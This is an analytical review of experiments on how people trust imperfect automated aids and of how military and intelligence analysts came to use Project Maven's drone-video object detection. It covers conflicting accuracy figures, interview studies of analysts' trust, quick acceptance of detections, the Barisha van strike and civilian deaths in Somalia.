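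Telling people how reliable an aid is makes less difference when they get feedback after every decision. In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a University of Michigan dissertation, Schuler (2024) compared people who knew how likely the aid's alarms were to be right with people who had to work it out. The informed group adapted only slightly faster.

Verbal descriptions of an automated aid can affect trust, as can numbers. In Spain (2009), 115 participants searched for military targets on simulated radar images with an imperfect aid. Spain described the aid as either an "expert" or a "novice", with a system confidence of 75, 50 or 25 per cent. Both the description and the confidence figure influenced trust and compliance. However, a word such as "expert" does not include an error rate, and neither does NGA's "machine-generated" label.

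How well people can see the video themselves also affects how often they rely on automation. In a drone-video experiment, 48 undergraduates watched clips for signs of people planting explosives. The researchers told them that an "automated analyst" had been right 78 per cent of the time, and they could hand over the decision on any clip to it. Haze in the video lowered the students' own accuracy and made them 2.24 times as likely to hand over the decision. Students given more information about how the automation worked answered more accurately. Students' reported trust predicted their accuracy, but not how often they handed over decisions.

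Since the stated accuracy never changed, the experiment can't show how trust responds to a better or worse aid. It does show that people relied on automation because their own view was poor. That would be sensible if the software detected objects in haze better than they did, but a detector trained on clear footage may fail in the same haze. Analysts would then depend on it most when it was least reliable. Some of the students also found the task confusing, which might have encouraged them to leave it to the automation.

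### Errors that users can see

A more recent experiment used text instead of images but is closer to intelligence work. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, recruited German soldiers from a master's course in intelligence and security studies. The soldiers had 30 minutes to answer questions about a 2017 poison gas attack in Syria using 50 news articles, about a third of which were directly relevant to the attack. Fourteen could use an AI tool that searched and summarised the articles and highlighted names, places and dates, while fifteen had an ordinary keyword search.

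The soldiers with the AI tool answered more questions correctly than the other group, and their estimates of the likelihood of various claims were closer to those of seven experienced analysts. But they were no more confident in their judgements. Nitzl and colleagues suspect that time pressure explains this, since both groups may have felt that they had left sources unread. The result doesn't show that the soldiers undervalued the tool, because confidence in one's own judgement differs from trust in it.

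Three soldiers had planned to use the name highlighter to find relevant articles, but gave up after it made mistakes such as labelling people as places. The AI search got both trick questions wrong. The correct answers were "none" and "nothing", but the search always found some passage that seemed to fit. The soldiers still rated the search as better than average for military analysis, but not the highlighter. Three people is a very small sample, and they may also have stopped using the highlighter because it duplicated what the summaries did. But a name in the wrong colour is easier to notice than a wrong search answer, which reads just like a right one. If that explains the ratings, trivial errors can damage trust more than serious ones when they are easier to notice.

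### Why false alarms and misses do different damage

A false alarm is also easier to see than a miss. If compliance (acting on an alarm) and narrow reliance (relaxing when there is no alarm) are distinct, false alarms should affect only compliance, making people slower to act on alarms, and misses should affect only narrow reliance, making people watch more closely when there is no alarm.

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested 32 undergraduates. Each used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. When the gauge left its safe range, the student had to press a button. These failures occurred in half of the 80 trials, which lasted 30 seconds each. One group had no aid, and another had an aid that was always right. Two more groups had aids that were right on 48 of the 80 trials,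 or 60 per cent. One caught every failure but raised 32 false alarms, while the other raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

| Aid | Alarms that were right | Silent trials without a failure | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Seconds to report a failure after a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3.03 | 0.91 (same trials, no alarm) |
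| Always right | 100% | 100% | 3.20 | 0.41 |
| Prone to false alarms | 56% | 100% | 2.04 | 1.69 |
| Prone to misses | 100% | 56% | 2.61 | 0.37 |

The students with the miss-prone aid behaved as predicted. They responded to its alarms as quickly as if it were perfect, and watched the gauge so closely when it was silent that they went along with only 5 per cent of its misses. This vigilance made their joystick control worse.

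False alarms did more harm. Students whose aid gave false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a true alarm as students with the perfect aid, presumably because they checked the gauge first, and they still went along with 35 per cent of the false alarms. They also controlled the joystick worse while the aid was silent, even though its silence always meant that nothing had failed. They were worse at detecting failures than students with no aid. Both imperfect aids were 60 per cent accurate overall, so comparing their overall accuracy would not have revealed these effects.

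Dixon and colleagues offer several explanations. The false-alarm-prone aid made far more noise, which is distracting. False alarms are also conspicuous and annoying, and may lead people to dismiss the whole system regardless of which kind of error it makes. Or people may check the gauge early to prepare for the next alarm. In this experiment the screen flashed red or green after every trial, so students learned about misses as well. Analysts searching satellite images usually don't learn about misses, so the imbalance is probably larger in their work.

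Schuler's results fit the simple prediction better. In the dissertation's pooled analysis of earlier experiments, people more often followed alarms without checking as precision rose (regression slope 0.74), and more often accepted silences without checking as silences became more reliable (0.89). Cross-checking fell as the aid improved. In a new experiment with 25 people in each of five conditions, participants did a joystick task while looking for threats in images. They appropriately adjusted their responses to alarms and silences separately.

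The disagreement may come from the set-up. Dixon and colleagues had only eight people per group, one of whom they excluded, and their false-alarm-prone aid went off in 72 of 80 trials. The students therefore had only eight silent trials in which to learn that silence was safe. A detector with a very low threshold might affect an analyst in the same way, because the screen would seldom be free of boxes. With fewer false alarms, people may well keep the two habits separate.

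Incentives also affect trust. Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton found that participants paid little attention to how the automation behaved and mostly responded to how often it raised an alarm. They attribute this to a simple reward structure with no explicit penalty for trusting the automation. An analyst whose report could lead to a strike has a much better reason to learn what kind of errors an aid makes than a student who loses a few points for a wrong answer.

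### Does an aid have to be 70 per cent reliable?

People who write about automation often say that an aid less than about 70 per cent reliable is worse than none. The figure comes from Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, who in 2007 pooled experiments in which people did the same task with and without an imperfect aid. They plotted the gain or loss in performance against the aid's reliability and fitted a line, which crossed zero at about 70 per cent. This is a threshold for performance and doesn't show when people begin to trust an aid.

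Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the exercise more formally for the US Federal Aviation Administration, using twelve studies. Their line crossed zero, the point where an aid neither helps nor hurts performance, at 65 per cent accuracy, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 39 to 72 per cent. On this evidence, an aid that is right half the time might help or hurt. The researchers found no reliable relationship between performance and the aid's hit rate, false alarm rate or precision, the figures an analyst is more likely to have.

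"Reliability" in these analyses is plain accuracy, which also gives credit for rightly staying silent. Rein and colleagues ran into the problem with a tool that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft may come too close. If they counted a large set of aircraft pairs that the tool had correctly ignored, it passed the 65 per cent mark comfortably. If they counted none, it failed. The launcher search described earlier has the same problem in an extreme form. At a threshold of 0.3, the software classified 9,499 of the 10,000 tiles correctly, so it was 95 per cent reliable, although only 4 per cent of its marks were right. An analyst who had to check 519 marks to find 19 launchers might disagree that it was well above the level at which aids help. (Checking 519 tiles is still much faster than searching 10,000, so the analyst might also be glad of it.)

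In *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, Monfort (2017) examined what changes the threshold for battlefield images. Nearly every factor mattered, including whether the aid missed vehicles or raised false alarms, whether the vehicles were near or far, whether the soldier had to find a vehicle or identify its type, and how performance was measured. These conditions strongly affected how well people performed but had weaker effects on how much they said they trusted the aid. Monfort suggests that people may not notice how an aid is changing their performance. If so, asking analysts whether a tool helps them is a poor substitute for measuring its effect on their work.

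There is also a theoretical reason to doubt any fixed threshold. A person who used an aid perfectly would never do worse with it than without it, since they could always ignore it, apart from the cost of being distracted. If the person's errors and the aid's errors are independent, and both judgements carry graded evidence, the best possible combination has a sensitivity of

$$d'_{\text{team}} = \sqrt{d'^{\,2}_{\text{person}} + d'^{\,2}_{\text{aid}}}$$

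Suppose a person has a *d′* of 1.5 and an aid has a *d′* of 3. With targets in half the images and no bias either way, the person alone would be right about 77 per cent of the time and the aid about 93 per cent. Together they could reach about 95 per cent. Even an aid with a *d′* of 0.5, right only about 60 per cent of the time, would improve the person's score slightly. When an aid lowers a real person's score, the cause is how the person uses it and the attention it takes.

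People often use automated aids badly, including good ones. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, an aid with a *d′* of 3 gave participants a yes-or-no judgement and an estimate of its certainty on every trial. Their performance was close to what the least efficient models of teamwork the researchers considered predicted, and they combined evidence with the aid much less efficiently than pairs of people do with each other. The researchers interpreted this as strong disuse of the aid. An aid's accuracy can therefore be far above 70 per cent and the aid can still improve performance much less than it should.

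The way an aid reports its answer can also change the outcome. In a baggage X-ray experiment, one version of an aid gave a plain alarm and another indicated how likely a threat was. With the plain alarm, operators' sensitivity rose steadily with the aid's reliability. With the likelihood alarm, it peaked at 80 per cent reliability and at 90 per cent fell below what the aid achieved alone, because the extra information gave operators more reason to overrule an aid that was usually right. Operators preferred the likelihood alarm when reliability was low, but trusted the automated decision most when reliability was high.

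### Errors cost more trust than successes earn

Most of the experiments so far measured trust once, at the end. Jessie Yang and colleagues at the University of Michigan instead had people rate their trust after each trial of a simulated drone surveillance task. Each rating depended heavily on the one before. An error lowered trust more than a success raised it, and these changes became smaller with experience until trust stabilized.

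Yaohui Guo and Yang described this pattern with a simple model. It keeps two running totals, α for good experiences and β for bad ones. Each correct answer adds a weight *w_s* to α, each error adds a weight *w_f* to β, and

$$\text{trust} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}$$

If a user starts with α at 8 and β at 2, trust is 0.80. If an error weighs three times as much as a success (*w_s* = 1, *w_f* = 3), one success raises trust to 0.82, and one error cuts it to 0.62. After 100 answers, 90 of them right, α is 98, β is 32 and trust is 0.75. Another error then lowers trust only to 0.74, because it is a smaller share of the user's accumulated experience, even though errors still carry the same weight.

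In the long run, trust in an aid with accuracy *r* settles at

$$\frac{w_s\,r}{w_s\,r + w_f\,(1-r)}$$

At 90 per cent accuracy and the same weights, this gives 0.75. Someone who weighted errors and successes equally would settle at 0.90, but would still lose more trust from an early error (down to 0.73) than they gained from an early success (up to 0.82), because an error is more surprising when trust is already high. A sharp fall in trust after a mistake therefore doesn't prove that a user is judging the aid unfairly. The level at which trust settles is a better test, but it still needs careful interpretation, because a questionnaire rating of 0.75 is not an estimate that the aid is right 75 per cent of the time.

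The model also suggests that low initial reliability can damage trust even if the aid later improves. In experiments where the aid's reliability changed as people used it, trust fell when reliability declined from 100 to 50 per cent, but it also fell when reliability started at 50 per cent and increased. Trust rose when reliability increased from 70 to 100 per cent. If an organisation fields a weak detector early, analysts may have already decided against it by the time it improves.

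Average trust can be misleading. The National Academies committee notes that when highly reliable automation fails, people sometimes split into two groups, one that still trusts it and one that turns against it, and that a person's general disposition to trust doesn't explain the split well. If half of a team rates a tool 8 out of 10 and the other half rates it 2, the average of 5 would wrongly suggest that the team's members have mild doubts.

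Behaviour may adjust more sensibly than ratings do. Schuler found that participants' checking and compliance moved towards a theoretical optimum as they gained experience. Some of their apparent carelessness was deliberate. They accepted lower accuracy in the threat task so they could focus more on the joystick, which improved their total score.

### From students to working analysts

Most of these results come from students or online workers, and professionals differ from them in ways that matter for trust. In *Using Eye Tracking Metrics and Visual Saliency Maps to Assess Image Utility*, Matzen, Haass and colleagues recorded eye movements while people searched radar images for targets, and found striking differences between the search patterns of professional analysts and novices. An aid that draws a novice's eye to something they would have overlooked may point an expert to something they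 have already examined and rejected. An analyst who is right 85 per cent of the time also has good reason to overrule an aid that is right 78 per cent of the time, while a student who is right 60 per cent of the time ought to follow it.

The most direct test of whether accuracy changes professionals' trust produced unclear results. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022) put 22 US Army drone operators in the Army's own flight simulator for an hour. The operators mainly searched a busy civilian area for a wanted person, but they also had to confirm or deny alerts from a new aid that detected enemy armoured vehicles. The alerts were right 90 per cent of the time for half of the operators and 70 per cent of the time for the other half.

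Two standard trust questionnaires showed no significant difference between the groups. Wilson and colleagues had expected a gap of about one standard deviation, based on earlier research, but found less than a fifth of that. The operators with the 90 per cent aid agreed more strongly with one statement, that when uncertain they believed the system over themselves. This is weak evidence of an effect, because the statement comes from one of the two questionnaires that showed no difference overall, and the researchers used a one-sided test, which makes it easier to reach significance.

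The experiment doesn't show that accuracy made no difference, either. The researchers had planned for 34 operators, but the pandemic cut recruitment short. With eleven people in each group, an experiment would miss even a true gap of one standard deviation about four times in ten. An hour with a secondary aid may also be too short for operators to notice the difference between 70 and 90 per cent accuracy, particularly when they are busy looking for someone else.

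Tiredness may also have affected trust. The operators came to the laboratory in the evening, most of them after more than twelve hours on duty. Among those who reported the most fatigue, the 90 per cent group trusted the aid much more than the 70 per cent group did. Among the least tired, the two groups hardly differed. Wilson and colleagues suggest that tired people are less willing to put effort into supervising an unreliable aid. Few student experiments could have found this pattern, because their participants are rarely so tired. However, splitting 22 people by accuracy and three levels of fatigue leaves fewer than four in the average group, so the finding needs testing in a larger experiment.

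The direction of people's responses seems to carry over best from one group to another. Students and Israeli Air Force experts both used a stated reliability to decide how readily to call a target, and students at Cameron and soldiers in Munich both turned away from an aid after seeing it make mistakes. There is less reason to apply the sizes of the effects, or a threshold such as 70 per cent, to a different group. Target rates are a particular problem because half the trials in the gauge experiment contained a failure, whereas real intruders and missile launchers are rare.

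The National Academies committee recommends field studies that combine measurement with close observation of people at work, partly because the same level of trust can be sensible in one situation and harmful in another. Feedback is perhaps the largest difference between the laboratory and the field. Dixon's students learned 80 times in 40 minutes whether they had been right, whereas a working analyst may never find out.

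## What makes military and intelligence analysts gain or lose confidence at work?

Most of the evidence about working analysts' trust comes from histories and interviews. The fullest history is journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026), based on hundreds of interviews about the Pentagon programme that gave drone-video analysts automatic object detection. There is little to check those interviews against, because the programme's budget is secret and reporters have been unable for years to get its records under freedom-of-information law. Kraus's review of the book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026), acknowledges that Manson's sources may sometimes have offered a curated view.

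### Maven's first users

Maven grew out of a cheap demonstration. A colleague of Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project until 2021, paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. According to Kraus, the model could put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. The demonstration impressed Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, who approved Maven in April 2017 and wanted AI in the field by the end of the year.

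In December the team took its algorithms to an airbase in Somalia that US special forces were using. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the armed services were resisting the project, so the team turned to a commander in Somalia whom one member already knew. A failure there would also upset fewer people than one elsewhere.

The first users disliked the software. It assessed each frame of video separately, so its boxes flickered on and off. Manson says that this distracted the operators and that the software was also "picking up everything". The operators soon stopped using it, and Kraus reports that they disconnected it.

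Analysts could make both complaints about a detector with perfect precision. A flickering box may be right every time it appears. A box around a parked car may also be right, and a tester would score it as a success, but an analyst watching a doorway has no use for it and still has to glance at it before dismissing it. So in a town with two hundred parked cars, a vehicle detector that never made a mistake could be unbearable to work with.

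The Maven team then sent a specialist who understood the work of watching drone video. The specialist worked among the analysts, in effect as free labour, and encouraged them to try the algorithms again and adjust how they used them. One question was whether to mark a person with a box or a blob. Manson explained to Hendrix that a blob might hide something on the person's shoulder, which could be a weapon. A box leaves the image visible, so the analyst can still check it.

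According to Manson, even the person responsible for selling Maven to its users thought it would never work. That changed during a live raid, when the software marked someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

In experiments, an error usually lowers trust more than a success raises it, yet here a single success seems to have made up for a good deal of annoyance. That may be because the software found a person in the bushes whom the analysts had missed, at a moment when missing them could have got people killed. A correct box around a truck that the analyst has already noticed gives no such reason to depend on the software. The detection was still weak evidence of accuracy, because software that marks nearly everything will eventually mark a hidden person. People also remember a success like this, but if the software had missed a second person who then crept away,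 nobody would have known.

Confidence spread slowly after that. In 2018 Maven reached more than 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan, but Kraus reports that many potential users remained reluctant. Manson says the technology was "extremely shonky" for years after the raid. In 2022 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to pass possible targets to Ukraine. Manson says it still wasn't good enough even then, though officials could now argue that Maven Smart System was very helpful.

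Palantir, a data-analysis company, built the Maven Smart System platform to show Maven's detections alongside maps and other intelligence. Analysts may value having everything on one screen even if they doubt many of the detections, so the platform's popularity doesn't necessarily mean that they trust the detector. The same was true of the first trials, in which a Navy program called Minotaur turned each detection into a position on a map, which analysts had been doing by hand.

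### Was Maven right 80 per cent of the time, or less than half?

Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) described trials of video-analysis software at an undisclosed location in the Middle East, using footage from small ScanEagle drones. After a few days, the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 per cent of the time. The team refined the algorithm six times in about eight days, and accuracy rose to around 80 per cent.

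Manson's research points to much worse results. Kraus, summarising Manson's account of Somalia, writes that the detections were wrong more than half the time. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of an article in The Intercept, cites two lower figures from Manson's book.

| Reported result | Place and conditions | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| About 60% correct, then about 80% | A site in the Middle East, December 2017, before and after refinement | Government Executive |
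| Wrong more than half the time | Somalia, early use | Kraus, from Manson |
| Below 30%, at times below 10% | First models, in new terrain and uncertain conditions | Bot Mutiny, from Manson through The Intercept |

Terrain probably explains some of the gap. The 2017 article says that the team had trained the models on thousands of hours of archived drone video from the Middle East. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw Maven, said that even the trial site there differed from the training video and might have more scrub, fewer buildings or unfamiliar animals. Somalia would presumably have differed more. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets Its First Mission* (2017) reported in May that about 95 per cent of the video from US drones and aircraft came from the campaign in Iraq and Syria, so there was much less from elsewhere for training. But Shabibi's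 *Maven's dawn* (2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept, says that the first training video came from Somalia. If so, unfamiliar terrain is a weaker explanation for what happened there.

The quick rise from 60 to 80 per cent also may not apply at other sites. If engineers adjust a model on one site's footage and then score it on more footage from the same site, they learn how well it works there. That is what the analysts stationed at that site want to know, but analysts in another country can learn very little from it.

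Shanahan's and Manson's figures may measure different things. Suppose a video contains 100 people, cars and buildings. The software labels 80 of them correctly, but also puts 100 boxes around bushes, rocks and shadows. It has identified 80 per cent of the objects, yet 100 of its 180 boxes, or 56 per cent, are wrong. Both figures could therefore be accurate for the same video, but the analyst would be much more aware of Manson's.

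Shanahan was speaking for a young programme that needed support, while Manson collected people's memories years later. Nobody has published the counts behind any of the figures. The safest reading is that early Maven could be right most of the time on footage its engineers had tuned it for, and mostly wrong elsewhere. An analyst who had read the 80 per cent figure and then saw that half the boxes on the screen marked nothing would have good reason to discount the next figure too.

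### Thirty incidents

Stephen Dorton and Samantha Harper, human-factors researchers at the US company Sonalysts, asked intelligence professionals to recall an event that made them gain or lose trust in an AI tool at work. They then coded each account for the factors present, a method called the critical incident technique. The participants had worked in various parts of the US military and intelligence agencies. *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Dorton, 2022) reports 30 incidents from 29 participants, one of whom supplied two.

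Explainability and performance were the most common factors, and most incidents involved at least two factors. The tools included ones that sorted text, processed signals or drew maps, so the results apply to video only by analogy.

In *Trustable AI*, Dorton and Harper reported early findings from nine naval incidents, four in which people gained trust and five in which they lost it. Explainability, which included understanding how the tool worked, came up in eight of the nine incidents, and usefulness in six. Errors and false alarms came up in three of the five losses and none of the gains. Endorsement by other people came up in two of the four gains and none of the losses. Nine incidents are too few to establish a rule, but it is plausible that a colleague's recommendation may lead people to try a tool and its mistakes may lead them to give it up.

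Explainability mattered because it let people work around a tool's faults. A signals-intelligence collector who understood a system's strengths and weaknesses used it to point out signals that a person might have missed, but didn't rely on it to classify them. Search-and-rescue planners who didn't understand the theory behind a mapping tool could not tell that somebody had given it bad data. Shanahan had a similar worry at Maven, and he and Weinbaum warned in an article that a machine-learning "black box" might produce answers that its operators could not readily explain. A confidence score alone doesn't help much because, as Dorton and Harper point out, a commander who asks an analyst to justify a finding is unlikely to accept ".79" as the answer.

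MITRE's *ELATE v1.2* (2024), a checklist for AI developers from a US non-profit research organisation, quotes more of what the participants said. Some intelligence users came to trust a tool with poor precision and a poor F1 score because they cared most about recall. They could never have gone through all the data themselves, and one said, "I had nothing to lose by using the tool." They were in the same position as the analyst in the launcher search who checks 519 marks instead of 10,000 tiles. The Somalia operators, however, were already watching the video, so each unwanted box added to their work.

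Another participant gained confidence in a tool because it "consistently gives results that are imperfect". An analyst who knows that a detector always labels buses as trucks can correct for it, and will also notice if it stops doing so. Analysts can't correct in this way for errors that come and go, like Maven's flickering boxes. But they can only allow for consistent errors that they know about, and they seldom know what a detector has missed.

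Users of one tool were troubled by its silences, because it ran constantly but gave no output until it detected its target. "We thought it was broken because it never worked," one said. That user felt much less nervous about the silences once indicators showed that the tool was running properly. However, such indicators can show only that the software is on, not that there was nothing to find.

People also lost trust when they could no longer check the tool against the evidence. When one system's designers introduced AI, they removed the raw data from the display. Users protested because they had relied on small cues in that data to see what the computer was missing, and the designers restored it. Maven's choice of a box over a blob raises the same issue, since a mark that hides the picture takes away the analyst's best means of judging the mark.

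People could also believe an output without being willing to act on it. Users of a mapping tool believed that its red, yellow and green areas were correct, but lost trust in the tool because they couldn't decide what red meant. Better accuracy wouldn't have clarified whether they should never enter a red area or only be more alert there.

The critical incident technique is good at finding reasons like these, but it doesn't reliably measure how much each one matters. People remember dramatic events better than a slow accumulation of small ones. They also can't recount incidents they never noticed, so misses are probably under-represented. A factor may appear in many stories because it is easy to put into words rather than because it is especially influential.

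### How other people affect trust in a tool

Most models of trust involve one person and one machine. Dorton searched the 30 incidents again for cases in which someone else's dealings with the AI had changed the participant's trust in it, and found 27.

| When | What other people did | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Took part in developing the tool as users or experts, or were left out | 10 |
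| Before use | Labelled or selected its data, well or badly | 7 |
| During use | Confirmed or disputed its output from independent sources | 4 |
| During use | Failed to recognise its errors | 2 |
| During use | Provided technical help on the spot | 1 |
| After use | Misused its output, or left it unclear how they had used it | 2 |
| After use | Gave users no way to send feedback to the developers | 1 |

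Seventeen of the 27 cases concerned events before the participant had used the tool. These cases offer some field support for Lee and See's expectation that reputation would affect trust in machines before any direct contact. They also go beyond reputation, because the participants often knew something specific about how the tool was developed, such as who had labelled the training data.

One participant described a labelling project in which the analysts varied in skill and could not answer "I don't know" or record how confident they were. The developers had no ground truth but trained the model on those labels anyway. A participant who knows this has a sound reason to doubt the model, and a test based on the same labels would not reveal the problem.

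People also had more confidence in a tool when they knew that users or subject experts had helped to design it. One person trusted a tool more because somebody was checking the data that went into it, and another valued being able to "yell across the hallway" for a quick fix. Maven's specialist in Somalia combined two of these roles, as somebody who knew the users' work and could help change the tool while they were using it. It's hard to say how much of the analysts' change of opinion was due to better software and how much to having the specialist there.

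For many analysts, independent confirmation is the closest thing to a test result. One participant gained trust after another intelligence unit confirmed that a threat the AI had identified was in the area. In a different case, analysts at another organisation said an output must be wrong, but it later turned out to be right. Without that later finding, the tool would have lost credit for a correct answer.

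Dorton cautions that some of the cases may reflect a judgement about whether the tool suited the job, rather than trust as such. Bad labelling may also matter only as a sign that the tool will perform badly, which would make it an ordinary performance factor. That second point is fair, but the finding is no less useful. Analysts who can't see a tool's error rate have to infer it, and how carefully people built the tool is a reasonable clue.

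Later work calls for more research of this kind. *Systemic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that researchers often examine trust in AI too narrowly and should make more use of methods that study people in their ordinary work. *What's Informing Trust and Adoption?* (2026) similarly questions the rationalistic approach that defence organisations often take to adopting AI, and studies adoption where people use it. RUSI, a British defence research institute, adds that better data and more interpretable models won't be enough to build trust without changes in military organisation, command, culture and leadership.

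### Resistance or reasonable caution?

Pierson attributes analysts' reluctance to adopt automated video analysis to professional accountability and fear of displacement. An analyst who worries about being held accountable for a wrong report has a reason to want the tool to be accurate, but one who fears being replaced by it may have a reason to want it to be inaccurate.

Imagery analysts have some reason to fear that AI will replace them. The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, counts geospatial intelligence among the fields that suit AI because their data are plentiful and measurable. Dorton and Harper listed concern about job replacement among the factors that could affect trust, but none of the naval findings they reported depended on it. This is only weak evidence that the concern doesn't affect trust, since people may be unwilling to tell an interviewer that they disliked a tool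 because it threatened their job.

The case for accountability is stronger, as one of the naval incidents shows. A junior sailor on an aircraft carrier off Virginia reported a dangerous aircraft or missile to the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's defence. The officer nearly called the crew to battle stations before realising from the ship's location and other intelligence that the threat could not be there. The sailor didn't know about a setting that made the software classify each contact as the most dangerous thing it couldn't rule out.

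The officer then lost trust in the sailor, the supervisor and their whole section, although the software had produced the false alarm they passed on. Dorton and Harper write that the sailor became afraid to make decisive calls, and that it took nearly half of the deployment to win back the officer's confidence. Anyone who saw this would have good reason to double-check the next alert, even from a system that was usually right.

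Analysts also have reason to be cautious about a tool's effect on their colleagues' skills. Two of Dorton's participants lost trust in AI because the people around them could no longer recognise its errors. In one workplace, according to MITRE, junior staff no longer learned to do the analysis by hand once the AI had arrived. The senior users trusted the combination of software and human checking less because the checking had weakened, not necessarily because the software had got worse. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, similarly argues that AI that writes text may reduce the back-and-forth with mentors through which junior analysts learn to think about problems and develop judgement.

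Still, not every refusal is sensible. An analyst who ignores a good detector will miss things, and may not be held responsible for misses that nobody notices. One way to tell caution from plain resistance is to see whether analysts reconsider when the software improves. The Somalia operators gave up on software that flickered and marked everything, then started using it again after a specialist helped them adjust it and it detected something they needed. People who only feared for their jobs would probably not have done that. But these operators were special-operations staff in the middle of a conflict, and may have had less to fear from automation than an imagery analyst at a desk in Virginia.

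### Accepting too readily

By the time Maven was in wide use, there was also evidence of too much trust in it. Kraus quotes an officer in Manson's book who described agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

This sounds like automation bias, but the quotation alone isn't enough to tell. Accepting detections quickly would be a good use of time if 98 per cent of those in the officer's queue were correct and accepting one only sent it to somebody else for a closer look, but reckless if 70 per cent were correct and the next step was a strike. The share of detections that the officer rejected would help to distinguish automation bias from reasonable reliance on the tool. Someone who accepts all of 100 detections from a tool with 90 per cent precision has let through about ten errors, even if they say they looked carefully.

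The pace of targeting gives some idea of the pressure on analysts. According to Kraus, the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to help pass 267 possible targets to Ukraine on its busiest day, an average of one every five and a half minutes. Manson told Hendrix that US forces hit a thousand targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran, or one every 86 seconds, though she added that AI was not necessarily the reason. The time spent on each target could be far longer than these averages, because many people work in parallel and may have prepared some targets long before. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a hearing in Washington in September raised the concern that people could no longer keep up with the checking.

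The number of human checks has also fallen. Manson's reporting from 2023 and 2024 found that people had been present at six points in the decision process leading to a strike. With Maven Smart System, computers were taking over at three of those points, and a person was becoming a supervisor at a fourth. People still made the final decision to strike.

A final human check can reassure people who rely on a tool's output, though not the person making the check. One user MITRE quotes trusted a targeting tool because a person had to approve each target it nominated: "A human verifying a nomination gives me much higher confidence." But if that person accepts a target every few seconds because the software is usually right, the user is relying on very little checking. The user may have good reason to trust the reviewer, and the reviewer to trust the software, yet a wrong target could still get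 past both people.

### The van at Barisha

The most troubling published case involving Maven occurred in October 2019, when US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. According to Shabibi, who draws on Manson's book for Maven's role, most of the surveillance was trained on the compound. Maven's software correctly detected a vehicle nearby that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

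The vehicle was a van carrying three men. Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo died. The third, Barakat, lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. He said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by the US broadcaster NPR, but never released the results.

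Later accounts weakened the evidence that the van was a threat. According to the public radio station WFDD, a pilot took secondary explosions after the first hit as a sign of weapons on board, but the Pentagon later reported that it could not establish what the explosions were. In 2019 a defence official said that, according to initial reports, shots were fired from the van at US helicopters, but a declassified email from 2020 said that no shots had come from it.

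As in Somalia, the software found something real that people had overlooked, and a test would have counted the detection as correct. The model's task was to detect vehicles, but the commander needed to know whether the people inside this one meant harm. Someone had to judge their intent from the detection, at night and in the middle of a raid.

No public account shows how much weight the commander gave to the detection, or whether anyone reviewed the video again before the attack, so this is not a proven case of automation bias. The commander might have done the same if a human observer had pointed out the van. The software's effect was to bring the van to the commander's attention. Higher recall brings more people and vehicles under suspicion, and unless the judgement of who is hostile also improves, some of those suspected will be people like Barakat.

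### Has detection reduced civilian harm?

Maven's supporters believe that better detection saves civilians. In 2021, a US drone strike conducted without Maven's help killed ten civilians in Kabul. A member of the Maven team later wrote that the victims would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the project. Google had declined to renew its Maven contract after its employees protested. Another team member, who had witnessed a deadly friendly-fire incident in 2011, told Manson that "[a]n algorithm would never have taken that shot." Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war.

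Software that spots a child walking into the frame could stop a strike that a tired analyst would have let go ahead. But the claims about Kabul and the friendly-fire incident are about what software would have done where nobody used it, and nothing in Maven's early record justifies the word "never". A Google engineer who opposed the project complained to Manson that people always say it will save lives but "don't really specify how". Kraus thinks this goes too far, since AI can plainly help by spotting civilians and warning signs, but agrees that the overall effect is unclear.

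The main opposing figures come from Airwars, which compared alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the totals.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

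Most of the 54 additional deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The other 19 came from more deaths per strike. The share of strikes with civilian casualties also rose, but with only 64 strikes in the first period, that difference could well be due to chance.

There are good reasons not to blame Maven for the rise. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened rules requiring near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. The Intercept acknowledges these factors. Manson's history adds that the first users in Somalia disconnected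 the software. It can hardly have influenced strikes while it was off, though no public account gives the dates when it was disconnected.

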